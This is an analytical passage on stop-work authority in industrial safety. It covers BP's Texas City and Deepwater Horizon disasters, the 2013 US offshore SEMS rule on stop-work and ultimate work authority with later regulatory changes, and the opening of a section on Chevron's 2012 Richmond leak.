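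BP's own investigators emphasised that the explosion would not have happened if the crew had followed the procedure. They were probably right, since the procedure called for the outlet valve to open automatically. But their finding does not explain why almost every crew for five years had departed from the procedure, or why managers kept certifying it as up to date. BP's safety record came under scrutiny again in 2010, when it was the operator of the Macondo well.

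### A review before startup and a right to interrupt

The CSB recommended that Texas City repair faulty equipment before any startup, fit its towers with several level indicators and suitable automatic controls, and show operators the balance between flows into and out of the towers. It asked BP's board to appoint a member with experience of refinery safety and to make sure staff could report incidents without fear of retaliation. It also asked the American Petroleum Institute and the United Steelworkers to develop limits on working hours, and OSHA to require companies to assess the safety effects of budget and staffing cuts.

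Repairing equipment before startup, like completing the pre-startup review, is a condition that somebody must meet before work begins. If workers have only a right to interrupt, the work continues unless somebody notices a danger, decides that it is serious enough and speaks up. A required review prevents the work from starting until named people have confirmed that it is safe. The managers who want the unit running then have to produce the evidence, and a technician with doubts about an alarm doesn't have to confront anyone.

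A startup review only helps if the unit cannot start without it. At Texas City the crew could open the feed valve whether or not anybody had signed. The signatures were also poor evidence that the checks had been done. A trainee, on a supervisor's instructions, initialled the steps confirming that staffing was adequate and that the crew had corrected any unsafe conditions. The review needs somebody outside the startup team to check the evidence, and a lock or permit that keeps the feed off until they have.

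Nobody reviewing the startup on 22 March, however thoroughly, could have foreseen that the supervisor would leave the next morning. A crew needs the right to interrupt work when something changes like this, preferably with conditions agreed in advance, such as pausing whenever the required supervisor is absent. It also needs an automatic trip for hazards it cannot see. After a 1994 explosion at a Texaco refinery in Wales, Britain's HSE recommended a trip that shuts off the feed to an overfilling tower. The tower at Texas City had no such trip. One with its own working level sensor would have cut the feed before dawn, when the liquid was only a few feet too high.

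## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: stop-work authority that went unused

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died. The rig burned for two days and sank, and the well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP (which held the lease), Transocean (which owned the rig) and Halliburton (which cemented the well) all had stop-work programmes. Bromwich, director of the offshore regulator, told Congress that the crew had several reasons to stop work that day but that nobody did (*Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, 2011).

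Two of the fullest accounts of what happened that day are BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) and the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. BOEMRE became the offshore regulator two months after the blowout, and its panel worked with the Coast Guard in a Joint Investigation Team. President Obama set up the commission, and Fred Bartlit was its chief counsel.

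### The well and its cement

The crew had finished drilling and was preparing the well for temporary abandonment, which means sealing it so that the rig can leave and another can come later to produce the oil. The seabed was about 5,000 feet down, and the bottom of the well was more than 18,000 feet below the rig. During drilling, a heavy fluid called mud filled the well and the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig. The mud's weight held back the oil and gas. Halliburton then pumped cement to the bottom of the steel casing that lined the well, to seal off the reservoir.

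BP planned to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet before adding a second cement plug. The pressure of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch (psi), is 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its height in feet. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon and seawater 8.6, so the change would reduce the pressure at the bottom of the well by 0.052 × 5.4 × 8,367, or about 2,350 psi, roughly 70 times the pressure in a car tyre. The well would then be "underbalanced", meaning the reservoir would push up harder than the fluid pushed down.

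From then on, the cement at the bottom of the well had to hold by itself. The blowout preventer on the seabed was open, and it could seal the well only if somebody noticed trouble in time to close it. BP's engineers ashore knew that this cement job was riskier than usual but did not stress this to the people on the rig.

### What the test should have shown

A negative pressure test exposes the well to the lower pressure while the crew can still put the mud back. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe, then closes a rubber ring in the blowout preventer around the pipe so that the weight of the mud in the riser above no longer presses on the well. They open the drill pipe at the rig and let fluid run out until the pressure falls to zero, then close it and watch the gauge. The gauge stays at zero if the cement is sound, and a rise in pressure means fluid is entering the well.

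The crew could also measure the pressure in the kill line, a separate high-pressure pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. Both pipes led to the same sealed space, so their gauges should have shown the same pressure. The Chief Counsel's Report compares them to two straws in one glass of water.

Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the negative pressure test, and the regulator did not require one. When Bob Kaluza, one of BP's two well site leaders, briefed the crew on the plan for abandoning the well, he left the test out. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's offshore installation manager, successfully insisted on adding it, which shows that a contractor's manager could challenge BP on this rig. But the written instructions did not give the pressures to expect or say what to do if the well failed the test. Kaluza later told BP's investigators, "We didn't talk about what if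 the negative test fails."

### The test, 17:00 to 20:00

Kaluza worked the day shift and Donald Vidrine the night shift. They directed the work for BP and, by industry practice, decided whether a test had passed. Transocean's driller, Dewey Revette, worked the controls under a supervisor called a toolpusher. Wyman Wheeler was the toolpusher until the shift changed at 18:00, when Jason Anderson took over. Harrell and the senior toolpusher, Randy Ezell, ranked above them, and any of these seven men could have stopped the work.

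| Time | Step | Pressure on the drill pipe | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:53 | Closed the ring around the pipe | 2,325 psi | About 1,600 psi |
| 16:58 | Let fluid out, then shut the pipe | Fell to 260 psi, rose to 1,262 psi | 0, staying at 0 |
| 17:26 | Let fluid out again | Fell to 0, rose to 773 psi | 0, staying at 0 |
| 17:53 | Let fluid out through the kill line | Fell to about 0, rose to 1,400 psi | 0, staying at 0 |
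| 19:15 | Watched the kill line for 30 minutes | 1,400 psi, with 0 on the kill line | 0 on both |

Nobody noticed that the first reading was about 700 psi too high, because nobody had worked out what it should be. The likely cause was that some spacer, a dense fluid the crew had pumped between the mud and the seawater to keep them apart, had stayed below the blowout preventer. BP had made the spacer from leftover material meant for plugging cracks in the rock, which spared it the cost of disposing of the material onshore. Revette or Kaluza could have paused the test at this point and flushed the spacer out with more seawater.

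At about 17:10 the crew saw the fluid level in the riser dropping. The rubber ring was leaking, and Harrell had them tighten it. The leak was a reasonable explanation for the readings up to then, but it could not explain the next one, because the crew had fixed it. When they let fluid out at 17:26, about 15 barrels came up instead of the three to five a calculation would have predicted, and the pressure climbed again. Kaluza, as the well site leader on duty, could have declared the test a failure then.

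After 17:53 the pressure rose to 1,400 psi, about what the reservoir would have produced at the surface if there had been no cement at all. Kaluza and Vidrine both saw that the rise needed explaining. According to the BP men present, Anderson attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud in the riser pressed on the rubber ring and squeezed the fluid below. Anderson said it happened all the time, and Revette had seen it too. Lee Lambert, a trainee well site leader, asked about it and accepted the answer. Transocean disputes these accounts, and neither Anderson nor Revette survived to give his own.

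Every industry expert consulted by Bartlit's team said that the bladder effect does not exist. Even if it did, letting the fluid out would have removed the pressure. Vidrine was uneasy and kept talking about the reading until, by his account, the crew found it "humorous". He insisted on a second test using the kill line. Pressure on the kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes, perhaps because spacer had clogged it, while the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. Shortly before 20:00, the group accepted the second test as a pass.

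Vidrine could have withheld his approval, and Anderson, Revette or Harrell could have refused to go on. More experienced people were also on the rig. Two BP managers, David Sims and Pat O'Bryan, were touring it with two Transocean executives, partly to discuss its low rate of injuries. One of the Transocean executives, Daun Winslow, had noticed that the drilling team seemed confused and had asked Harrell and Ezell to stay and help. Nobody showed the BP managers the test results. When O'Bryan read Kaluza's written explanation of the bladder effect a week later, he replied with several lines of question marks.

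### The call to Houston

At about 20:52 Vidrine spoke by phone to Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer in Houston. In the BOEMRE panel's account, Vidrine told him there was pressure on the drill pipe but none on the kill line. Hafle replied that a successful test could not produce those readings, and suggested trapped pressure or a valve in the wrong position. Vidrine said he was fully satisfied with the test. Hafle did not pursue the matter or open the live data, which he could have seen from his desk.

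The Chief Counsel's Report differs in saying that Hafle had the data on his screen during the call, and it is less definite about whether Vidrine mentioned the 1,400 psi. On either account, Hafle knew that something had gone wrong with the test, and the crew had not spent the evening persuading him. He could have asked Vidrine to stop pumping until they had gone through the readings together. BP and Transocean later calculated that the well became underbalanced between 20:50 and 20:52, so the call came at almost the same time as oil and gas began to enter the well.

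### The last hour

The crew had started pumping seawater again at 20:02. Revette and an assistant driller, Stephen Curtis, were supposed to watch for a kick, an unwanted flow of oil or gas into the well. So was Joseph Keith, a mudlogger with 18 years' experience, who worked for Halliburton's subsidiary Sperry Drilling and monitored the well from a separate cabin. The most direct way to detect a kick is to compare the fluid going into the well with the fluid coming out.

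That evening the crew made this comparison very difficult by moving mud between several tanks at once. Keith testified to the BOEMRE panel that he could not monitor the volumes properly, and that somebody should have stopped the job because of all the movement. He had not done so himself because he "just didn't think of it at the time". Another mudlogger, Cathleenia Willis, had told an assistant driller early that day that pumping mud to a supply boat would limit her monitoring. The assistant driller promised to deal with it but never got back to her.

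At 21:01 the drill-pipe pressure began to rise, when it should have kept falling as light seawater replaced heavy mud. Keith was on a short break. The drillers did not notice the change, and neither did he when he returned. At 21:08 the crew stopped the pumps for a routine check of the returning fluid. Keith looked at a camera and saw no flow, although a meter showed the well flowing for about a minute longer than it normally did after the pumps stopped. Over the next six minutes, with the pumps off, the pressure rose by another 250 psi. Keith, Revette or Curtis could have called a halt, and Vidrine could have delayed the restart. But Vidrine thought everything looked fine, ordered the pumping to resume and went to his office.

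Ezell phoned at about 21:20 to ask how the work was going. "It's going fine," Anderson told him. Ten minutes later, Revette noticed a difference between the pressures in the drill pipe and the kill line, and the crew shut down the pumps to investigate.

By shutting off the pumps, the crew had stopped work at least ten minutes before mud reached the rig floor, but this did not make the well safe. The well was flowing by itself, and somebody needed to close the blowout preventer. The pressure rose by about 550 psi in five minutes. Revette had a colleague release some of it, but it quickly rose again. Bartlit's team found no sign that the crew checked directly whether the well was flowing, which would have settled the question, though an expert advising the BOEMRE panel concluded that they began such a check at 21:38. The crew did not tell Keith about the problem or call Vidrine, Ezell or Harrell.

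Mud poured onto the rig floor soon after 21:40. Anderson closed part of the blowout preventer, but gas had already passed it and was expanding up the riser. The first explosion came at 21:49. Anderson, Revette and Curtis were among the dead.

### What each investigation concluded

In its September 2011 report, the Joint Investigation Team's BOEMRE panel named the failed cement as a central cause of the blowout, and the misreading of the test as a cause of the loss of control. The panel called the crew's failure to stop work a "contributing cause". It called Hafle's failure to resolve the strange readings, and the crew's complacency, only "possible" contributing causes. All the witnesses who testified had known about their stop-work authority, so publicizing it better would probably not have helped.

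Bartlit's team, working for the presidential commission, traced every technical failure to management. The companies had relied on people's judgement without giving them the training, information or procedures to exercise it. The team also thought the long search for agreement on the test had probably obscured who was responsible for the decision. It argued that making everyone accountable can work well for personal safety and stop-work authority, but can leave nobody feeling responsible for process safety. Sims had told BP's investigators that accountability for drilling safety was "more like 'we are all accountable'".

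The National Academy of Engineering and the National Research Council concluded in a December 2011 study that work to replace the mud went ahead although several tests had failed to show that the cement was sound. Before continuing, BP needed evidence that the well was sealed, just as it had needed a completed review before the startup at Texas City.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reported last and had company records and trial testimony that the earlier investigators lacked. *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (CSB, 2016) points out that oil and gas flowed undetected for almost an hour, and that the blowout preventer depended mainly on someone detecting the flow. It recommends teaching crews to recognise the mental habits that lead people to explain away bad news. *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (CSB, 2016) uses the two conflicting gauges and Vidrine's call to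 Hafle as case studies. *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (CSB, 2016) finds the offshore rules introduced after the disaster too weak on worker participation, partly because they did not provide for elected safety representatives.

In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier, of the federal trial court in New Orleans, found BP grossly negligent and Transocean and Halliburton negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. Following BP's lead as operator was therefore not a full defence for Transocean, the drilling contractor.

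### Did the crew know enough to stop?

The BOEMRE panel found no evidence that the crew were aware of the "multiple anomalies" of 19 and 20 April. In the next sentence, it listed the crew's failure to stop work after encountering multiple hazards and warnings as a contributing cause. Both findings can be true, because stopping would have prevented the blowout whether or not the crew knew of the anomalies. But, as at Texas City, the right to stop work was no use to workers who did not see the danger.

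The first statement is also too strong, given the panel's own evidence. Kaluza, Vidrine, Anderson and Revette all saw the 1,400 psi reading and discussed it at length, but did not understand what it meant. Keith knew he could not measure the flow properly, and Revette and Anderson saw the conflicting pressures at 21:30. Nobody seems to have put these facts together and concluded that the well was flowing, but several people knew something was unexplained.

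These people therefore failed to stop work mainly because they didn't recognize the danger, but they knew enough to justify a pause. Transocean's policy obliged employees to interrupt an operation "to prevent an incident", wording that suits someone who can already foresee an accident. A rule to stop work whenever a safety reading is unexplained or a required measurement is unavailable would have served Keith and Vidrine better. Hanford's procedure comes close, since it lets workers stop when their instructions are unclear.

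Someone outside the group could also have checked the test before the crew removed more mud. Several of BP's onshore managers told Bartlit's team that they would have insisted on more testing if the rig had called. They had an interest in saying so, though O'Bryan's question marks make their claim easier to believe. BP has apparently since required its well site leaders to call shore about these tests. Hafle's conversation with Vidrine shows that a call is not enough if the engineer can accept a colleague's assurance. The engineer should be required to look at the readings and approve the next step before pumping resumes.

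Transocean had a warning from another rig that it could have shared with the Deepwater Horizon's crew. In December 2009 a crew on one of its North Sea rigs replaced mud with seawater after a successful negative pressure test. The barrier they had tested then failed, and oil and gas came up the well, but the crew closed it in time. Transocean warned in an advisory of 14 April 2010 that "tested barriers can fail", but sent it only to its North Sea staff. It had posted a shorter advisory online for all its rigs without telling the Deepwater Horizon's crew about it.

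### Fear of reprisal and the Lloyd's Register survey

In March 2010, the month before the blowout, the consultancy Lloyd's Register surveyed workers on the Deepwater Horizon for Transocean. According to Urbina's report in *The New York Times*, only about half of those interviewed felt they could report actions leading to a risky situation without facing reprisal. Their fear came more from decisions made in Houston than from the rig's own leaders. Workers also admitted in the survey that they had entered false safety data.

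The BOEMRE panel quoted other parts of Lloyd's Register's work, in which the auditors found a strong team culture on the rig and a high level of trust between crews. But supervisors worried that workers did not always recognise the hazards around them.

These findings are compatible, because people can trust their colleagues on the rig and still fear head office. But the survey is weak evidence that fear kept anyone silent on 20 April. Neither Keith nor Lambert gave fear as a reason. Vidrine risked looking foolish in front of an experienced crew, which may have mattered more that evening than the risk of dismissal. Trust may also have done some harm, since Kaluza told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the bladder effect so many times, it must be real. Fear can't be ruled out, because so many witnesses died, but ignorance and misplaced confidence explain more of what people are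 known to have said and done.

### Divided authority

BP decided what to do with the well, while Transocean's crew worked the controls and watched for kicks. Most of the others aboard worked for other contractors. BP and Transocean had a document meant to connect their safety systems, but it did not cover well control. During the test, BP's men deferred to Anderson's experience, and Transocean later argued that its crew had relied on BP's men to judge the result. A technician from Weatherford, another contractor, described the usual attitude: "Third party, we do what the company man requests."

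Authority within BP was also unclear. A reorganisation in April had separated the engineers from the people running operations. On 17 April John Guide, who managed the well site leaders from shore, wrote to Sims that last-minute changes had brought the leaders to their wits' end. "What is my authority?" he asked. Sims replied that he had to leave for dance practice but could talk that afternoon, and urged Guide to stay positive. Guide and Sims were senior enough to stop the work without invoking any special right, and Bartlit's team saw no reason they could not have paused it until the planning caught up.

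The companies still disagreed about responsibility after the Joint Investigation Team reported. BP acknowledged its own role but stressed that the accident had multiple causes and involved other parties, whom it encouraged to admit their roles too, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011). Halliburton said that BP alone was operationally responsible for every contributing cause in which the panel had named Halliburton, according to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo report draws mixed response*.

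### The cost of another hour

BP paid about $533,000 a day for the rig, or roughly $22,000 an hour. When the well blew out, it was at least 38 days behind schedule, and BP had spent more than $142 million on it against an original budget of $96 million. Twelve of the 13 performance evaluations that the BOEMRE panel reviewed for BP staff on the project included cost savings as a measure. Transocean based 60% of its rig employees' bonuses on cost-related items and 20% on safety.

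Cost probably influenced the plan more than it influenced how people read the gauges. BP saved money by reusing the spacer and saved time by not running a log to evaluate the cement. But the well site leaders and crew spent almost three hours on the pressure test, and Vidrine ordered a second one when he could have accepted the first. They would have been unlikely to do that if they were rushing to save $22,000. Almost everyone investigators asked denied feeling unusual pressure over time or money. Bartlit's team still thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns influenced decisions, perhaps unconsciously.

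### Transocean's defence of its crew

Transocean argued that its drillers and toolpushers were "tradesmen", not engineers, and could not have been expected to interpret a complicated test, but acknowledged that it did not train them to do so. Its investigator called the later pressure readings a confusing signal that had taken months of work to explain.

The defence is somewhat persuasive. A pressure chart is much easier to read after months of study than while lining up pumps, and Transocean's crew had neither a written standard for the test nor a full account of the risks in BP's cement job. But a negative pressure test is essentially a deliberate search for a kick, and Transocean considered its crew expert at detecting kicks. Bartlit's team also found it hard to reconcile the claim that the crew could not interpret the test with the crew's confident explanation of the result. When strange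 pressures appeared again at 21:30, the crew did not ask BP's well site leader for help.

An earlier sign that the crew needed help came on 8 March, when the well kicked for about 30 minutes before anyone detected it. Revette, Curtis and Keith were all involved in the monitoring. Guide asked Transocean's rig manager, Paul Johnson, how to improve the crew's awareness of hazards. Johnson consulted people on the rig and replied that none of them could think of anything they were not already doing. If the crew could not interpret the readings, as Transocean maintained, the company's policy required them to stop work for a danger it had not taught them to recognise.

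## The US offshore rule of 2013: stop-work authority and ultimate work authority

When the Macondo well blew out, stop-work authority on rigs in US waters was left to company policy. A 2013 federal rule made it a legal requirement, and also required operators to identify one person on each facility who decides when stopped work may resume. These requirements, in sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are part of a larger set of rules requiring every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a documented programme for finding and controlling hazards.

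### From voluntary standard to law

For years the offshore regulator encouraged operators to follow an API standard for safety and environmental management programmes. It studied accident reports and traced most accidents to four parts of the standard: hazard analysis, the management of changes, operating procedures and the condition of equipment. In June 2009 it proposed to make only those four compulsory. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, it instead made the whole standard compulsory in the first SEMS rule, BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010).

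The existing rule did not require stop-work authority. BOEMRE proposed adding it on 14 September 2011, the same day its panel named the crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause of the Macondo blowout. The proposal (Federal Register, 2011) also covered audits, employee participation and the reporting of unsafe conditions. BOEMRE estimated that the full proposal would cost about 130 companies a total of $26.9 million a year, or roughly $200,000 each. It noted that a single blowout in 1987 had cost $274 million, about ten times the proposal's total annual cost.

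The regulator received 35 sets of comments. By the time it published the final rule on 5 April 2013, BOEMRE had split in two, and the half responsible for safety was called BSEE. The rule (Federal Register, 2013) gave operators until June 2014 to comply with most of its provisions and until June 2015 to meet the new audit requirements. It differed from the proposal in several ways.

| | 2011 proposal | 2013 rule |
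|---|---|---|
| Danger to people | Death or serious harm, immediately or before enforcement could remove the danger | Death or serious harm, with no time limit |
| Danger to the environment | Significant and imminent harm | Significant harm |
| Holder of ultimate work authority | A person everyone knows by name | A person or a position |
| Facilities working together | No provision | One holder over all of them |
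| Reporting unsafe conditions | A posted notice and a card for each worker | A posted notice |
| Auditors | Entirely independent of the operator | An independent team leader; the operator's staff may take part |

### The power to stop

Section 250.1930 defines the "imminent risk or danger" that justifies a stop as anything at work that a reasonable person would expect to kill or seriously injure somebody, or to significantly harm the environment. The 2011 wording included a time limit and was close to the test OSHA must meet before it asks a court to stop work. Without that limit, the definition can cover a danger that may take days to cause harm, such as a slow leak. It also lets workers act to protect the sea or the air when nobody is in danger. But the word "imminent" remains, and a worker who has not read the definition may think they have to wait until an accident is about to happen.

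Under the offshore rule, workers may stop work "when an imminent risk or danger exists". At Hanford, a worker only has to believe that there is a danger. The offshore definition covers conditions that can reasonably be expected to cause harm, even if they later prove harmless. A worker with only a vague suspicion is in a weaker position. The rule does not mention unexplained readings or missing measurements, which were the warnings the Deepwater Horizon's crew had.

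Some companies argued that most offshore work is dangerous to some degree, so the authority should apply only to significant dangers outside the ordinary. BSEE refused to raise the threshold because "significant" is difficult to quantify. It added that operators have the flexibility to decide which activities and risks their stop-work programmes need to address. This was an odd concession, since the rule itself exempts no activity, and an operator could use the concession to justify a narrow programme.

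The operator's procedures must give all personnel, including contractors' staff, "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal," to stop work or decline a task. The word "responsibility" makes stopping work a duty as well as a right, and the United Steelworkers oppose making it a duty.

People of every rank must comply with a stop at once, so a well site leader who thinks a stop is mistaken has to stop first and argue afterwards. The person in charge of the job is responsible for making the stop orderly. In its commentary on the rule, BSEE says the person who called the stop should discuss the problem with colleagues and supervisors, but the regulation does not make this a condition of stopping.

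Two further clauses are meant to keep workers aware of the authority. Operators must cover it in orientation for new personnel and review it at every safety meeting. They must also include it as a standard statement in each job safety analysis, a written list of a job's steps, their hazards and the precautions against them. The crew's immediate supervisor leads the analysis, everyone taking part signs it, and the person in charge of the facility approves it before work starts. A crew that repeats the same job under unchanged conditions may not need a new analysis each time, so its members may not see the statement every day.

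Drilling contractors supported the principle. Their trade association, IADC, wrote in *Revisions to Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2011) that all offshore workers should be able to stop any task they are involved in or can see is unsafe. But it objected that the proposal covered only activities under the offshore regulator's jurisdiction. The Coast Guard regulates cranes, fire protection and much else on mobile rigs, so a worker might have had to know which agency regulated a crane before stopping a lift. BSEE deleted the phrase that set this limit.

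Other commenters thought the programme should stay voluntary, saying that stop-work authority had failed in past accidents because workers feared reprisal. BSEE replied that a mandatory programme would promote safety and make sure everyone knew of their responsibility. This did not answer the objection, because BOEMRE's own panel had found that everyone from the Deepwater Horizon who testified already knew about their authority. Workers needed better protection if fear had stopped them from acting, or training in what a dangerous reading looks like if they had not recognised the hazard. The SEMS rules do require training in recognising hazards, which may help more than another reminder of the right to stop.

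IADC also complained that the regulations did not define "work". BSEE thought the industry understood the term well enough. The term is clear when the work is a crane lift, but less clear when the danger comes from a decision engineers make onshore, such as the design of a cement job. A worker on the rig might see the risk only once the crew is carrying out the plan.

### The power to restart

Work may resume only when the person with ultimate work authority (UWA) on the facility determines that the danger does not exist or no longer exists. The rule requires a written record of the decision "as soon as practicable", so the crew may restart before the record is complete.

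One commenter wanted the immediate supervisor of the task to make this decision. BSEE disagreed, reasoning that the UWA holder is best qualified because they are responsible for safety and operations on the whole facility. BSEE was right, because the supervisor is often the person whose job the stop has interrupted, and may not know what other crews are doing nearby. The drawback is that a crew with a minor problem may call its stop a pause, or not declare it at all, to avoid involving the most senior person aboard.

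BSEE gave no general explanation for letting everyone stop work but only one person restart it. The main reason is probably that a mistaken restart can kill people, while a mistaken stop delays work. A worker needs to notice only one hazard to stop a job, and the more people who can act on what they notice, the better. Whoever restarts the job needs to know that the crew has dealt with that hazard and that nothing else on the facility makes the job unsafe. If several people could approve a restart, an impatient supervisor could also keep asking until one of them agreed.

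A single decision-maker is also easier to hold accountable than a group that seeks agreement, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew did over the pressure test. Under section 250.1931, the operator must make sure everyone knows who has ultimate work authority and who is in charge of each operation, including when the responsibility passes to someone else. The 2011 proposal would have required everyone to know the holder by name. Several companies preferred to designate a position because crews change regularly, and BSEE agreed.

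The rule's weakness is that it leaves almost everything to the UWA holder's judgement, and one confident manager can misread a gauge as easily as a group can. It sets no standard of evidence for a restart and does not require a second opinion from an engineer. The holder need not consult the worker who called the stop or, unlike at Hanford, get a union safety representative to agree. The rule also doesn't cover what happens if the worker still believes the job is dangerous. The worker may decline the task if there is an imminent danger, but the UWA holder has just decided that there isn't.

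For drilling contractors, the most contentious part of the proposal was who would hold ultimate work authority. To IADC, the draft seemed to require that the person in charge of a mobile rig hold it in every case. IADC cited the Cascade/Chinook complex, where seabed equipment, a floating production vessel, shuttle tankers and possibly a drilling rig are all part of one operation. A rig manager who is there only briefly may be a poor choice to command the whole operation. The draft also did not say who would be in charge when several facilities worked together.

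BSEE responded by adding a sentence on combined operations. If facilities are attached and working together, or working close to each other, the operator must identify one person with authority over the entire operation. The operator must take account of the Coast Guard's rules on who is in charge of a vessel or platform when choosing that person. The provision does not cover distant platforms that share a pipeline, as Piper Alpha's neighbours did.

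One commenter said that the UWA holder for a platform where nobody lives might be elsewhere offshore or on land. BSEE insisted that the holder be on the platform when a crew is working there. The person approving a restart is therefore more likely to have seen the hazard, not just heard about it over the radio.

The last clause requires the operator's programme to authorise the UWA holder to take the most effective action the holder judges necessary to deal with an imminent danger, so the holder should not need to wait for permission from shore.

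### What audits and records can show

An outside auditor must check each operator's SEMS programme within two years of its introduction and every three years after that. The operator must send the regulator its audit plan at least 30 days beforehand, and the regulator may change the list of facilities to visit. Within 60 days of the audit, the operator must submit the findings and a plan to correct any deficiencies, naming the people responsible.

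The auditors are less independent than BOEMRE first proposed. Companies objected that there were too few qualified outsiders and that the operator's own staff knew its programme best. The final rule requires only the team leader to have no affiliation with the operator. BSEE also dropped its plan to approve each auditor itself and instead approves the bodies that accredit them. It named the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry organisation, as one it would rely on.

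It is much harder for an auditor to check whether a contractor's welder would dare to stop the operator's job than to check that every job safety analysis includes the stop-work statement and that new workers attended their orientation. One commenter suggested that every operator commission an independent, anonymous survey of its safety culture at least once every three years. BSEE saw value in the idea and said it might consider such a survey later, but the current rules do not require one. This was a missed opportunity, because Lloyd's Register's survey on the Deepwater Horizon found that workers feared reprisal, which a check of training records would have missed.

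Operators must document stop-work training and reviews and keep those records for two years. The written restart decisions should fall under the general requirement to keep SEMS records for six years. But these provisions do not require operators to count stops, record failed attempts to stop work or report either to the regulator. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether workers stop dangerous jobs more often than they did before 2013.

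In 2011 BOEMRE said it intended to publish combined audit results and develop measures of compliance. Such results would show how many programmes had deficiencies, but a programme can meet every written requirement and still go unused. The regulator's totals of citations and shut-ins don't show whether programmes are used either, because they combine violations of many different rules.

Workers, including cleaners and caterers, can also report hazards and possible violations anonymously to the regulator, BSEE, by telephone or online. Some companies wanted workers to notify the operator first, but BSEE declined to require it. It did drop the card with the hotline number after companies said workers would lose it. Reporting anonymously is safer for the worker than stopping work in view of everyone on the deck, but a report cannot halt a job that will be over in an hour.

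### Penalties, contractors and dismissed workers

If an operator's programme does not comply, the regulator can issue a citation, impose a civil penalty or begin proceedings to put the operator on probation or disqualify it from operating offshore. Using these powers to protect a particular worker would be difficult, because the operator could show that its written procedures promise no reprisals and that it removed the worker from the job for some other reason. The written procedures would not be a complete defence, since the regulator can also check whether people follow them.

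It is less clear whether the regulator can penalise a contractor. In October 2011 BSEE cited Transocean over the Macondo blowout, apparently relying on a regulation that made the operator and whoever performed the work jointly responsible for compliance. IADC feared that contractors would next be liable for an operator's failure to run its SEMS programme, although the 2010 rule did not require contractors to have their own. BSEE said in 2013 that it was considering such a requirement, but the current rules still place the duty on the operator. In *United States v. Moss* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of criminal charges against contractors after a fatal platform explosion, holding that the offshore regulations they were charged under did not apply to them. The operator is therefore the more reliable target for enforcement, even when the contractor punished somebody for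 stopping work.

The rule gives a dismissed worker no procedure for complaining about retaliation and no right to reinstatement or lost pay, so the worker would have to find a remedy in another law or in a contract. Fining the operator would not restore the worker's job. Contractors' staff are especially exposed, since an operator can ask their employer not to send them back. They may also have had no say in the stop-work procedure, because the rule requires the operator's management to consult its own employees about the SEMS programme, but not contractors' staff.

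### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Sections 250.1930 and 250.1931, which cover stop-work authority and ultimate work authority, had not changed by mid-August 2026. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), issued two months earlier, adopted or updated 63 technical standards and amended several other SEMS sections, but not these two.

A larger revision, known as SEMS III, may follow. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a planned proposal to adopt the 2019 edition of the API standard, address cybersecurity and update the audit requirements. The summary does not mention stop-work authority, though BSEE could use new audit requirements to test whether workers exercise it. The same agenda includes a proposal for all future offshore regulations to expire five years after they take effect unless the department extends them. If that proposal becomes final first,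 any improvements in SEMS III could lapse while the original requirement for stop-work authority remained.

On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, signed an order merging the regulator, BSEE, with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leases the seabed to oil companies. The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps all existing regulations in force. The office that collects oil revenue stays separate. According to the order, the two bureaus duplicated each other's management, and the root causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster were mainly failures by companies, not the structure of the old regulator.

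Critics fear a return to the earlier conflict of interest. Two days before the order, Democratic lawmakers asked for an investigation and warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Former investigators of the old regulatory system had also warned of safety problems (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

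The department is right that companies caused the blowout, but this does not show that separating leasing from safety was unnecessary. One director is now responsible for both, under an order that also aims to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Offshore workers depend on this agency to investigate their anonymous reports and to act when an operator breaks its promise of no reprisals. The director has nine months from the order to decide the new structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and a year to report on what the agency has done to expand and modernise inspections.

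## Refineries and construction sites since 2012: new cases and new rules

The offshore rule of 2013 does not cover refineries or building sites. Three accidents at such sites between 2012 and 2022 followed warnings that many people had seen: a leaking pipe at a Californian refinery, growing cracks in a Miami footbridge, and a day of upsets at a refinery in Ohio. In each case, removing the danger required shutting down a whole processing unit or closing a road, not just stopping one task, and the people with doubts left that decision to others. California has since changed its refinery rules to distinguish between refusing a task and shutting down a unit.

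### Richmond, 2012: working around a leak

At about 15:50 on 6 August 2012, an operator at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle beneath a pipe 14 feet above the ground. The pipe carried oil at about 640°F from the main column of a crude unit, where refining begins. Oil was dripping from it about 40 times a minute. The operator saw that nobody could isolate the pipe from the column, so the only sure way to stop the leak was to shut down the unit. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), the staff instead spent more than two hours trying to find the exact source of the leak.

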